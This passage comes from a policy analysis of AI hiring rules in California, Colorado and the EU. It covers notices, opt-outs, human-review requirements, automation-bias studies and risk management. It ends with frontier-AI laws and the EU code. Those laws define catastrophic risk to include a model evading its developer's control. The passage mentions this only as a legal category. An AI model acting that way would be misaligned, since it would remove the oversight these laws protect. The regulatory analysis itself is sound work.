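The opt-out is the hardest part to put in a common notice. If the tool doesn't qualify for California's hiring exception and the employer offers no human appeal, the notice must tell the Los Angeles applicant that she can opt out and how. Colorado's act gives the Denver applicant no such right. If she reads the same sentence, clicks the link and learns that she can't opt out, the notice has misled her, and the August draft forbids misleading communications.

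The employer could honour the opt-out everywhere, which would make the sentence true but require a second way of assessing applicants in Denver and Berlin. Or it could write "if you live in California" above that paragraph. This takes less work, but each paragraph like this is useless to everyone who lives elsewhere.

Labels on web pages cause a smaller version of the problem. The August draft requires the form for exercising rights to be headed "Consumer Rights under the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act". Crenshaw suggested adding the word "Colorado" to distinguish the form from those that other places require. Without it, a Californian who opens a shared form could easily mistake the act for a California law.

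### Naming the data broker and revealing the score

The Chamber objects most strongly to the parts of Colorado's rules that an employer would find hardest to apply elsewhere. Under both drafts, an applicant who asks can learn the sources of her data by name, including data brokers, courts, schools and former employers. The October draft also presumes that the employer knows where its vendors got the data. Crenshaw argues that some employers can't trace this, that naming sources exposes commercial relationships, and that categories such as "public records" should be enough. He points out that the act mentions only "types, categories, and sources", and argues that the word "categories" would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source.

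That last argument is weak, since nobody can tell from a broker's name whether it supplied a salary history or a criminal record. The complaint about tracing is stronger. A broker may have bought its records from another broker, and an employer with thousands of applicants would have to answer for suppliers it has never dealt with.

The Chamber warns that disclosing scores would give away companies' proprietary models. Whether that is likely depends on the model. If a score is a weighted sum of 20 known factors plus a constant, the formula has 21 unknowns, and 21 sufficiently different applicants who compared their scores could in principle solve for all of them. A coaching firm might collect enough scores to do this, but one applicant with one score learns almost nothing about the formula. The August draft also lets employers withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they are doing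 so. Employers that answer access requests in California may already be disclosing the model's output there.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* says that communications should be clear and accessible and that people need an effective way to use their rights, but it doesn't specifically defend named sources or scores. The August draft comes closer to doing so by requiring explanations that let an average person decide whether to seek a correction or a review. An applicant who learns only that "a data broker" has her employment dates wrong doesn't know whom to write to. In October, EPIC, a privacy advocacy organisation, and two other groups called the rules a positive step that still leaves deployers ways to evade responsibility.

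Whichever side prevails, a practical problem remains. The August draft forbids employers to demand proof of identity from someone who only wants information about the tool and its inputs, but a list that names an applicant's school and last employer is itself personal. A private link in the letter to the applicant, too long to guess, would probably satisfy both concerns.

### Would anyone read the combined notice?

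Suppose the wording that all three places share takes 150 words, the Californian part 350, the Colorado part 60 and the European part 120. The combined notice then has 680 words, of which the Denver applicant needs 210. At 250 words a minute, reading it takes her almost three minutes instead of 50 seconds, and she has to work out which parts apply to her.

People rarely give long notices much attention. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, found that a typical policy on a popular website had about 2,500 words and would take ten minutes to read. They estimated that an American who read the policy of every site they visited would spend about 200 hours a year on it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 students to join an invented social network. About three quarters skipped its privacy policy. The others spent an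 average of 73 seconds on a text that needed about half an hour, and 98% of the participants missed a clause in the terms of service that claimed their first-born child as payment.

Shorter or simpler notices do not reliably improve understanding. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues (2009) tested 749 internet users on several formats, including layered policies, which put a short summary in front of the full text. Readers of the layered versions answered faster but less accurately than readers of ordinary policies, and no format let people understand the companies' practices reliably. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) found that neither simpler wording nor a warning label had much effect on comprehension or changed what people were willing to reveal.

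All of this concerns privacy policies, which people encounter while trying to get something else. A rejected applicant has a much better reason to read five sentences about her own score, so the letter after the decision may work where the earlier notice fails. That counts against moving more of the explanation into the first notice just to have a single notice.

Length can also become a legal problem. Colorado's draft requires plain, straightforward language that suits the reader, and California's rules require an explanation in consumer-friendly terms. Adding a paragraph to cover Germany can therefore weaken a notice that was adequate in Colorado, even if every sentence is accurate.

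The employer would do better to keep one set of approved paragraphs and have the application site assemble a notice from them for each applicant. California's privacy law protects the state's residents wherever the job is, so someone in Los Angeles who applies for the post in Denver should still see the Californian notice. The site therefore has to ask applicants where they live before it shows them anything else or asks for a CV.

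## Can one human-review step meet every human-oversight rule?

Software can assemble a different notice for each applicant with almost no extra work, but a recruiter must spend time on each application she reviews. An employer therefore has more to gain from a single review step than from a single notice. Suppose the employer in Los Angeles, Denver and Berlin removes its automatic cut-off score of 60. A recruiter now opens every application, sees the tool's score, checks the file and decides whom to interview, and she can overrule the score.

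The legal effect of the recruiter's review depends on the rule. Under some rules, it determines whether the law covers the tool. The EU AI Act requires the vendor to design the tool so that people can oversee it. Other rules give a rejected applicant the right to have a person look at the decision afterwards. A crosswalk that linked all of these to one control called "human review" would wrongly imply that the recruiter's review satisfied them all.

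### Four ways to use a score

How much the review changes depends on how the recruiter treats the score. The table compares four versions of the same hiring process.

| How the employer decides | California's ADMT rules | Colorado's ADMT act | GDPR Article 22 | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool rejects everyone below 60 | Apply | Applies | Applies | High-risk |
| The recruiter confirms the score without opening the file | Apply | Applies | Applies | High-risk |
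| The recruiter reads the file and the score, and gives the score the most weight | Do not apply | Applies | May apply to the score itself | High-risk |
| The recruiter judges the file herself, and the score plays a small part | Do not apply | Does not apply if the employer can prove this | Does not apply | High-risk |

The first two rows have the same result under every law, so adding a recruiter who only clicks "confirm" doesn't help the employer. The laws give different results for the third row, which probably describes a lot of ordinary hiring.

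For human involvement, California requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse other information as well, and have the authority to change the decision. Each condition can fail without anyone noticing. A reviewer might think a score of 41 means that the applicant meets 41% of the job's requirements, when it actually ranks the applicant against past applicants. If she opens only the files of people who scored between 50 and 70, she hasn't analysed the other information about everyone else. And if she needs a manager's approval to interview someone who scored below 60, she may lack the authority to change the decision.

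None of the conditions limits how much weight a reviewer may give the score. A recruiter who analyses every file and still agrees with the tool nine times out of ten meets the conditions, and the employer does not have to provide a pre-use notice or opt-out under the ADMT rules.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's act applies when the tool's output "materially influences" a decision, and ranking or scoring people can be enough. Before the state published its first draft rules, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that this threshold was much lower than California's.

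How low the threshold is depends on the meaning of "de minimis", the act's term for a factor too small to count. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions in August. Under Standard 1, a de minimis factor has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact, and a factor doesn't become de minimis just because others mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor can be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role.

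Suppose the recruiter rejects an applicant mainly because he has never run a payroll, and his low score makes her slightly more confident in that decision. The score probably counts under Standard 1, so the act would apply, but it may be de minimis under Standard 2, so the act may not apply. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), Fisher Phillips told employers that the choice of standard would decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools were regulated.

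The October draft adopted Standard 2, which brings Colorado closer to California, but added a presumption that the employer has to rebut. Under Rule 6.1, as Crenshaw describes it, the state presumes material influence when the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it is consistent with the outcome. The recruiter who sees a score of 41 and rejects the applicant triggers the presumption even if the score made no difference to her.

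Under the August wording of Standard 2, the employer can rebut it with evidence that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, that the outcome was consistent with that information, and that she had the authority to decide on that basis and the knowledge to understand what she read. The October draft also accepted a hard cut-off that the employer applies consistently. For example, if the employer rejects everyone without a required licence, the licence requirement explains the outcome, not the score.

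Crenshaw objects that the trigger confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools. A small calculation supports part of this. Suppose the tool is right about 95% of applicants, the recruiter judges them without looking at the score and is right about 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

With a tool that is right only 60% of the time, they agree on 58% of cases. The better tool would match the outcome far more often, although neither tool influenced anyone.

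The objection is weaker against the presumption as a whole, because the employer can rebut the presumption and only the employer knows what the recruiter read. An applicant in Denver could hardly prove that nobody opened her CV. In practice, the burden falls on employers that review files properly but keep no record.

Colorado's Attorney General has since moved from the October draft to adopted rules, issued on 19 November, according to Staney (2026) in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article on recruiting. The presumption remains, now in Rule 6.2, and the evidence that can rebut it includes whether the reviewer "had the time reasonably necessary" for her own review. A log that shows 300 decisions in an hour, or 12 seconds each, would therefore count against the employer. Evidence that the employer decided against the tool's output helps the employer.

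In a hiring example from the adopted text, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

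These rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December. Staney also reports that a court order in xAI's lawsuit suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The act still takes effect on 1 January, so an employer that waits for the ruling before keeping evidence would have none for the decisions it makes in the meantime.

An employer could also avoid scores altogether. The act's definition of ADMT, published by the Colorado General Assembly, excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information "for human review of administrative processing". A tool that only puts CVs into a common layout may fit that exception, but one that also ranks the candidates does not, because the act lists ranking as a way to affect an outcome.

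### When the score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so any real human involvement seems enough to avoid it. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities explained that a "token gesture" doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also advised organisations to record the degree of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment. So far, this resembles California's test.

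The EU's Court of Justice complicated matters in December 2023 with its ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and passes the figure to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weightings secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

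The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would have a gap, because SCHUFA would owe no explanation for a decision it hadn't made, and the lender couldn't give one without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

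Under the ruling, the Berlin recruiter's presence at the end of the process may not be enough to keep the scoring step outside Article 22. Even if she reads the whole file, she may be drawing strongly on the score if she nearly always follows it. If Article 22 does cover the scoring, the scoring would need one of the article's exceptions, along with its safeguards for the applicant.

Who has to provide them depends on the vendor's role. A vendor that scores people for its own purposes and sells the results, as SCHUFA does, would be responsible for the decision itself. If a vendor only runs the tool on the employer's instructions, the employer is probably responsible for both the score and the rejection.

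The Court didn't say how much reliance is too much. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases, which makes SCHUFA an extreme example. As with Colorado's presumption, agreement alone is a poor measure of reliance, because a careful recruiter will often agree with an accurate score. An employer could measure the score's influence by hiding it from her in a random sample of cases. If she rejects 80% of low scorers without seeing their scores and 83% when she sees them, the score changes few of her decisions, whereas a rise from 50% to 95% would mean it changes many.

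### Oversight that the vendor has to design

Under the AI Act, by contrast, human review can't exempt the scoring tool from the high-risk rules. The Act exempts systems on its high-risk list that pose no significant risk, for example because they don't materially influence decisions. But this exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and a tool that predicts how well applicants will perform profiles them.

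Article 14 of the AI Act requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Besides the stop function, the tool has to enable the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to do four things:

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
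- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all.

The vendor builds some of these measures into the tool and identifies others for the employer to carry out. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the vendor supplies an excellent review screen but the employer never assigns anyone to it, the vendor has done its part and the employer has broken the law. A well-trained recruiter can't make up for a vendor's failure to include an override button.

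When these duties begin to apply to hiring tools, the employer should be able to reuse the training it gave the recruiter for the California test.

Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. One of them may be the system's operator, according to a recital. The logs must identify the people who verified the result. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

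The word "separately" matters because it affects how many false matches get through. Suppose each verifier lets through 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both let the same false match through 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If the second verifier sees that the first clicked "confirmed" and goes along with it, the rate stays close to 30%. The same software can produce either result, depending on whether it shows the second verifier the first one's answer.

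### A second look after the rejection

A rejected applicant may also be able to ask for a review after the decision, but the recruiter who acted before the decision often can't carry out that review.

Colorado has the most detailed rule. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law requires, whenever feasible, an independent reviewer who didn't make the original decision and isn't a subordinate of the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the employer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) may not assist in the review. Staney reports that the adopted rules keep this ban and the deadlines of 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to finish the review.

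The draft also says that a review is meaningful if it could change the outcome. The reviewer starts by working out what may have gone wrong. If the Denver applicant has eight years of payroll experience and the tool read "8 yrs" as eight months, the employer can correct the error and run the process again. If the tool read everything correctly but had no information that two of her four employers had gone bankrupt, running it again would not help, so the reviewer has to consider the bankruptcies as new evidence.

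In one of the draft's examples, a shop's credit card system rejects a customer whose credit score is below the threshold. The reviewer only has to confirm that the system worked as intended, so a "meaningful human review" can consist of checking the software.

The right applies only as far as the review is commercially reasonable, and the employer has to prove that it isn't. The factors include the harm to the applicant, whether it can be reversed, the cost, and the employer's size. The August draft presumes that a review is reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies a basic human need. The law firm Ogletree (2026) thinks dismissals could trigger this presumption. Rejecting an application for one clerk's job is a weaker case, so the employer would have to weigh the factors.

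Crenshaw argues that the October version goes further than the act, which he says requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. His summary omits the duty to consider relevant primary evidence, which the August draft traces to the act's own definition of meaningful human review. The rules on independence and retaliation, however, appear to be the Department's additions.

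In California, an employer that has to offer applicants an opt-out can instead let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, Zweifel-Keegan explains. When an employer makes a solely automated decision based on consent or a contract, the GDPR gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation but not to a review.

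The table compares the rules on both kinds of review. The Colorado entry on review after a rejection uses the August draft.

| Rule | Who reviews | When | Authority | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, human involvement | Someone who can interpret the output | Before the decision | To make or change the decision | The test names none |
| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | A decision-maker with relevant knowledge and enough time | Before the decision | To decide on the basis of their own review | Evidence of that review |
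| GDPR, avoiding a solely automated decision | Someone competent | Before the decision | To change the decision | Degree of involvement, in the impact assessment |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people whom the employer assigns | While the system is in use | To override the output or stop the system | Automatic logs, which the employer keeps for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two trained people, separately | Before anyone acts on a match | To confirm or reject the match | Logs that identify both |
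| California, appeal | Someone who can interpret the output | After the decision, if the applicant appeals | To overturn the decision | Records of the request and the response |
| Colorado, meaningful human review | A trained person independent of the first decision, whenever feasible | Within 45 days of the applicant's request | To approve, modify or override the decision | Reviewer's identity and training, times, evidence, written reasons |
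| GDPR, human intervention | A person acting for the employer | After the applicant's request | To change the decision | No set form, but the employer must be able to show compliance |

One procedure can serve several rules on review before a decision. Suppose the recruiter reads the file, records a provisional judgment, then sees the score and makes the final decision. This fits California's test because she analyses the output as well as the file. It also gives the employer evidence for Colorado and, in Berlin, makes it harder to argue that she drew strongly on the score. The vendor still has to build a tool that allows this sequence.

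The recruiter who made the original decision can't also do the review Colorado requires after a rejection. An employer with two recruiters can have each review the other's cases, provided neither reports to the other. But if both recruiters review every application in advance, as with biometric matches, neither will be independent when an applicant complains.

California requires the reviewer to analyse the tool's output, while Colorado bars ADMT from assisting the reviewer. These rules are compatible in later reviews if the screen shows the original score as the thing under review. Colorado's August draft itself requires a record of the reviewer's access to the tool's inputs and principal factors. Having AI assess the applicant's appeal afresh is riskier. An AI summary of her letter might escape the ban, since Colorado's act excludes some summarising tools from its definition of ADMT, but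 writing "no AI in this step" into the procedure is simpler.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Psychologists have known for decades that people can miss a machine's errors. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight. Students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. Recent experiments test tasks much closer to the recruiter's.

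In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations and choose which candidates to interview, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs and used names and memberships to indicate race. Without an AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

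These participants could see the CVs and were free to ignore the AI, so they formally came close to meeting California's conditions. But they were volunteers in an experiment and were not accountable to real applicants, so a professional recruiter might have done better.

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gives reason to doubt that one human-review step can meet every human-oversight rule. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override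 the AI.

Nearly all the rules require some form of training, but training alone doesn't stop reviewers from being misled by AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. With only 44 participants, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the direction is clear.

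The design of the review screen also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. This extra work made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many review screens similarly let reviewers accept a score with one click but ask for a written explanation of an override. Colorado's August draft avoids this bias for reviews after a rejection by requiring the reviewer to write a justification whether she approves the output or overrides it.

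### Can a compliant review make things worse?

A reviewer can miss the tool's mistakes and can also overturn its correct decisions. Let *e* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that she wrongly reverses. The share of wrong decisions after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the tool scores 1,000 applicants and gets 50 wrong. The recruiter catches 15 of the 50 but wrongly reverses 19 of the 950 correct results. That leaves 35 + 19 = 54 errors, four more than without her. At that rate of wrong reversals, she would have to catch 19 of the 50 just to match the tool alone.

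She could meet every legal test for review before a decision while producing this result, because none of them sets a minimum catch rate. They specify what a reviewer must know, see and be able to do, which is necessary but not sufficient for correcting errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm by giving institutions a reason to adopt faulty tools and someone to blame when the tools fail. He proposes that agencies show that their form of oversight works before they adopt a tool.

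One good reply from defenders of human review is that the experiments concern particular tasks and the results vary widely. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (a standardised effect of −0.23, usually considered small). But the combination beat both when people alone outperformed the AI (+0.46), and it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). A recruiter may well judge unusual careers better than the tool does, and the employer then gains by having her check those.

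Some experienced staff have caught software errors at work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, which probably helped them notice the errors.

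Another reply is that some errors do more harm than others. If a reviewer looks only at rejections, a wrong reversal gives the employer an unnecessary interview, while a missed error deprives an applicant of the chance of a job. Both count equally in the total of 54 errors. A review that adds a few needless interviews may be worth having even if it leaves more errors overall.

The strongest case is for review after a rejection, because the applicant can supply facts the tool never had. For example, if an applicant writes that two former employers went bankrupt, the reviewer has a specific claim to check. By contrast, the experiments mostly test whether people notice errors in information already in front of them. Review after a rejection helps only applicants who ask for it, so a right to review can't replace a check on the tool as a whole.

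Staney's worry about time applies to all of these arguments. Employers bought scoring tools to get through applications faster. Reading 300 files for six minutes each takes 30 hours, and a recruiter who is allowed three hours will approve the tool's decisions without properly reviewing them. Colorado's adopted rules are the only ones compared here that name the time available as evidence, although the AI Act's requirement that the employer give overseers the "necessary support" could cover it.

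An employer can test whether its review corrects errors by adding invented applications with deliberately wrong scores to the recruiter's queue and counting how many she catches. The AI Act may eventually make such figures useful to the vendor too, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". The European standards bodies have not yet finished the harmonised standard on human oversight, which could set out how to measure effectiveness.

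## Can one risk-management process meet every risk-management rule?

An employer can plant wrong scores in a recruiter's queue to measure how many she catches. The number is of little use until someone decides how many misses are too many, preferably before seeing the result. Such decisions are central to risk management, which several laws and standards require in similar steps. The company lists what could go wrong, judges how likely and serious each risk is, reduces the worst ones, tests the result and keeps monitoring. The vendor of the scoring tool might therefore hope to keep one risk register for every market.

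### Who stands to lose?

Suppose the vendor notices that its tool marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, many of them mothers returning to work. The vendor puts the chance of a lawsuit at 2% a year and the cost of one at €500,000, so it expects to lose €10,000 a year. Removing the fault would cost €60,000, and the vendor plans to replace the tool in three years.

Under a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, a company assesses risks against its own policy and objectives. It must also consider the consequences for individuals and society, but its management decides how much weight to give them. A vendor that cares mostly about cost could accept this risk, since €30,000 is less than €60,000, and document the decision properly in its risk register.

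Article 9 of the AI Act concerns the harm that one high-risk system can do to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, not the vendor's own losses. The mothers bear the harm, and the vendor has to remove or reduce it through design as far as technically feasible. The repair is still technically feasible at a price of €60,000.

Laws on the most capable AI models, such as California's SB 53, concern catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A tool for choosing payroll clerks will not cause harm on that scale, so a risk register built for SB 53 would have no entry for the mothers. California's privacy regulations use another standard, under which a business that must assess risks weighs the risks to people's privacy against the benefits of processing their data.

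One risk register can hold all of this if it records who would suffer each harm, but the vendor still can't use one rule to decide which risks to accept.

### Article 9, step by step

Article 9 will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, and it binds the provider, which here is the vendor. The risk-management process has to run for as long as the tool is in use. The vendor first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the tool as intended. It then estimates those risks, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using a tool built for clerks to score would-be managers. Once the tool is on the market, the vendor adds any risks its monitoring reveals.

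The vendor then takes measures in a set order. It first tries to design out the risk, for example by removing employment gaps from the score. If the tool can still infer a gap from the dates on a CV, the vendor adds a control, such as an alert to the recruiter. Finally, it gives employers information and, where appropriate, training. A vendor that could have removed the fault can't just warn about it in the manual. Vendors do not have to manage risks that neither design nor information could reasonably reduce.

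The vendor must also test the tool before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it set beforehand. Suppose it decides that the tool may misread the length of an applicant's experience in at most 2% of CVs, and that it wants to be 95% confident of this. If it finds 6 errors in 500 CVs, a rate of 1.2%, the tool fails. A tool with a true error rate of about 2.4% would still produce 6 or fewer errors one time in twenty, so the vendor can't rule out a rate above its limit. If it finds 12 errors in 1,000 CVs, the rate is again 1.2%, but the tool passes because the highest true error rate the vendor can't rule out falls to about 1.9%.

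Setting the threshold first stops the vendor from choosing 3% after the smaller test and declaring success. The Act doesn't stop it from choosing 3% at the start. (Testing error rates separately for, say, disabled applicants also takes sensitive data, which other laws restrict.)

Finally, the vendor has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The second judgement can fail when every one of the first kind succeeds. If ten independent faults each affect 0.5% of applicants, the share affected by at least one is

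1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.049

A vendor might reasonably accept one applicant in 200 but not one in 20. The Act sets no threshold, and the vendor makes the judgement itself because providers of hiring tools assess their own conformity. A harmonised standard on risk management could narrow the choice, but the standards bodies have not finished it.

Article 9 lets providers fold these steps into the risk processes that other EU laws require, but it has no such provision for American law. Bowen and Lölfing, in *Patchwork vs Framework*, conclude that a single compliance process can't satisfy both sides, because the EU demands proof before a high-risk system goes on sale while American states mostly supervise its use afterwards. They expect companies to run parallel processes that share inputs. The test on 1,000 CVs is a good example, since Colorado also requires developers to tell employers about a tool's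 known limitations.

### Four texts on catastrophic risk

The rules for developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, look much more alike. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as a bill, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect the same day, but its duties on frameworks and audits start in 2028. In the EU, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act's safety duties.

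Lawyers disagree about how alike the state laws are, and each view fits a different part of the laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's act "another unique state standard", citing its much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

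The definitions support the first view, because all three states define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. The model must materially contribute to the harm in a single incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. All three states cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York amended its law to identify large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

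The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the EU's duties apply and the states' don't. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the state laws apply too, because they count later training.

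The EU's idea of harm is also broader than the states'. Developers who follow the EU code must always examine four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and the harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The states' definitions leave out a model helping somebody swing a national election with personalised lies, because this need not cause any deaths or loss of property. They also leave out ten separate poisonings with ten victims each, since no single incident hurts more than 50 people. A risk register built for the EU code should therefore contain nearly everything that the states call catastrophic, while one built for the states would miss some risks that the EU code covers.

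The code also goes further in what developers must do with the register. They must set criteria for acceptable risk and, if a model fails these, add safeguards and assess it again (Samwald et al.). SB 53 requires a large developer to review its assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but doesn't require it to find the risk acceptable.

### One published framework in two versions

All four texts centre on a framework, a document in which a developer describes how it manages these risks. California's SB 53 lists ten topics for it, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the use of outside assessors and the risks of using a model inside the company. Illinois and New York list the same ten, but New York asks the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them, while California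 and Illinois ask how it "approaches" them. A framework detailed enough for New York should therefore satisfy California and Illinois.

This agreement places little burden on developers because the states let them choose their own standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that SB 53 prescribes no standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Two developers could set very different thresholds for what counts as dangerous and both comply.

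For Europe, the framework needs several extra parts. A developer has to justify when in training it runs quick evaluations, describe the safeguards for each risk tier, explain who is responsible for what, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. The states require a passage on how the developer uses national and international standards.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has shown how one framework might cover both the EU code and SB 53. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer, with a key that marks which passages come from each. The August 2025 version drew on the code and on existing company policies. In November METR added material from SB 53, including a footnote on standards and a section on reports about internal use, but most of the document still came from the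 EU code.

That is fair evidence, but not proof, that one framework can serve both places. METR warns that its draft template may not fully comply with either text, and doesn't consider it state-of-the-art, as the EU code requires a framework to be. A developer who copied the structure would still have to supply the thresholds, safeguards and reasons.

"Threshold" has two meanings that a crosswalk between these frameworks and Article 9 needs to keep separate. The vendor of the scoring tool sets a level of performance that the tool must reach before sale, while a frontier developer sets a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. METR's August version, for instance, suggests a tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. An improvement helps the vendor meet its threshold but brings the frontier developer closer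 to needing extra safeguards. Even if the vendor builds its tool on the developer's model, evidence that the model can't help make a bioweapon gives the vendor no information about employment gaps.

Disclosure rules produce two versions of the framework, one public and one unredacted. The states require large developers to publish the framework on their websites. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, as long as they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Developers who follow the EU code give the Commission's AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirming the framework or an update. The states allow 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A developer that updates one master text can therefore send it to the AI Office first and use the rest of the 30 days to decide what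 to redact from the public version.

Combining the laws' requirements in one framework also carries a legal risk, because all three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The limit in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the Illinois General Assembly chose the same amounts. With the EU in mind, a developer might commit in its shared framework to reassess its best model every six months, as METR's template does in most circumstances. SB 53 doesn't require this, but California can fine the developer if it misses the date.

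Developers can respond by separating their legal obligations from their voluntary commitments. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This may keep ambitious promises out of the text that the states enforce. But the voluntary policy still carries legal risk, because the states also penalise materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer manages catastrophic risk.

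The reports that accompany each new model follow the same pattern. The states accept a public system card, the document that many developers already release with a model, if it contains the required information. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so a developer that publishes only a PDF designed for human readers may need a second file. The AI Office receives a fuller model report before the model goes on the market.

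Some filings are separate from the framework. Large developers must send all three states a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they arrange another schedule. They can send the same summary to each state. New York and Illinois also require a statement of who owns the company, which must be renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

### What an outside audit adds

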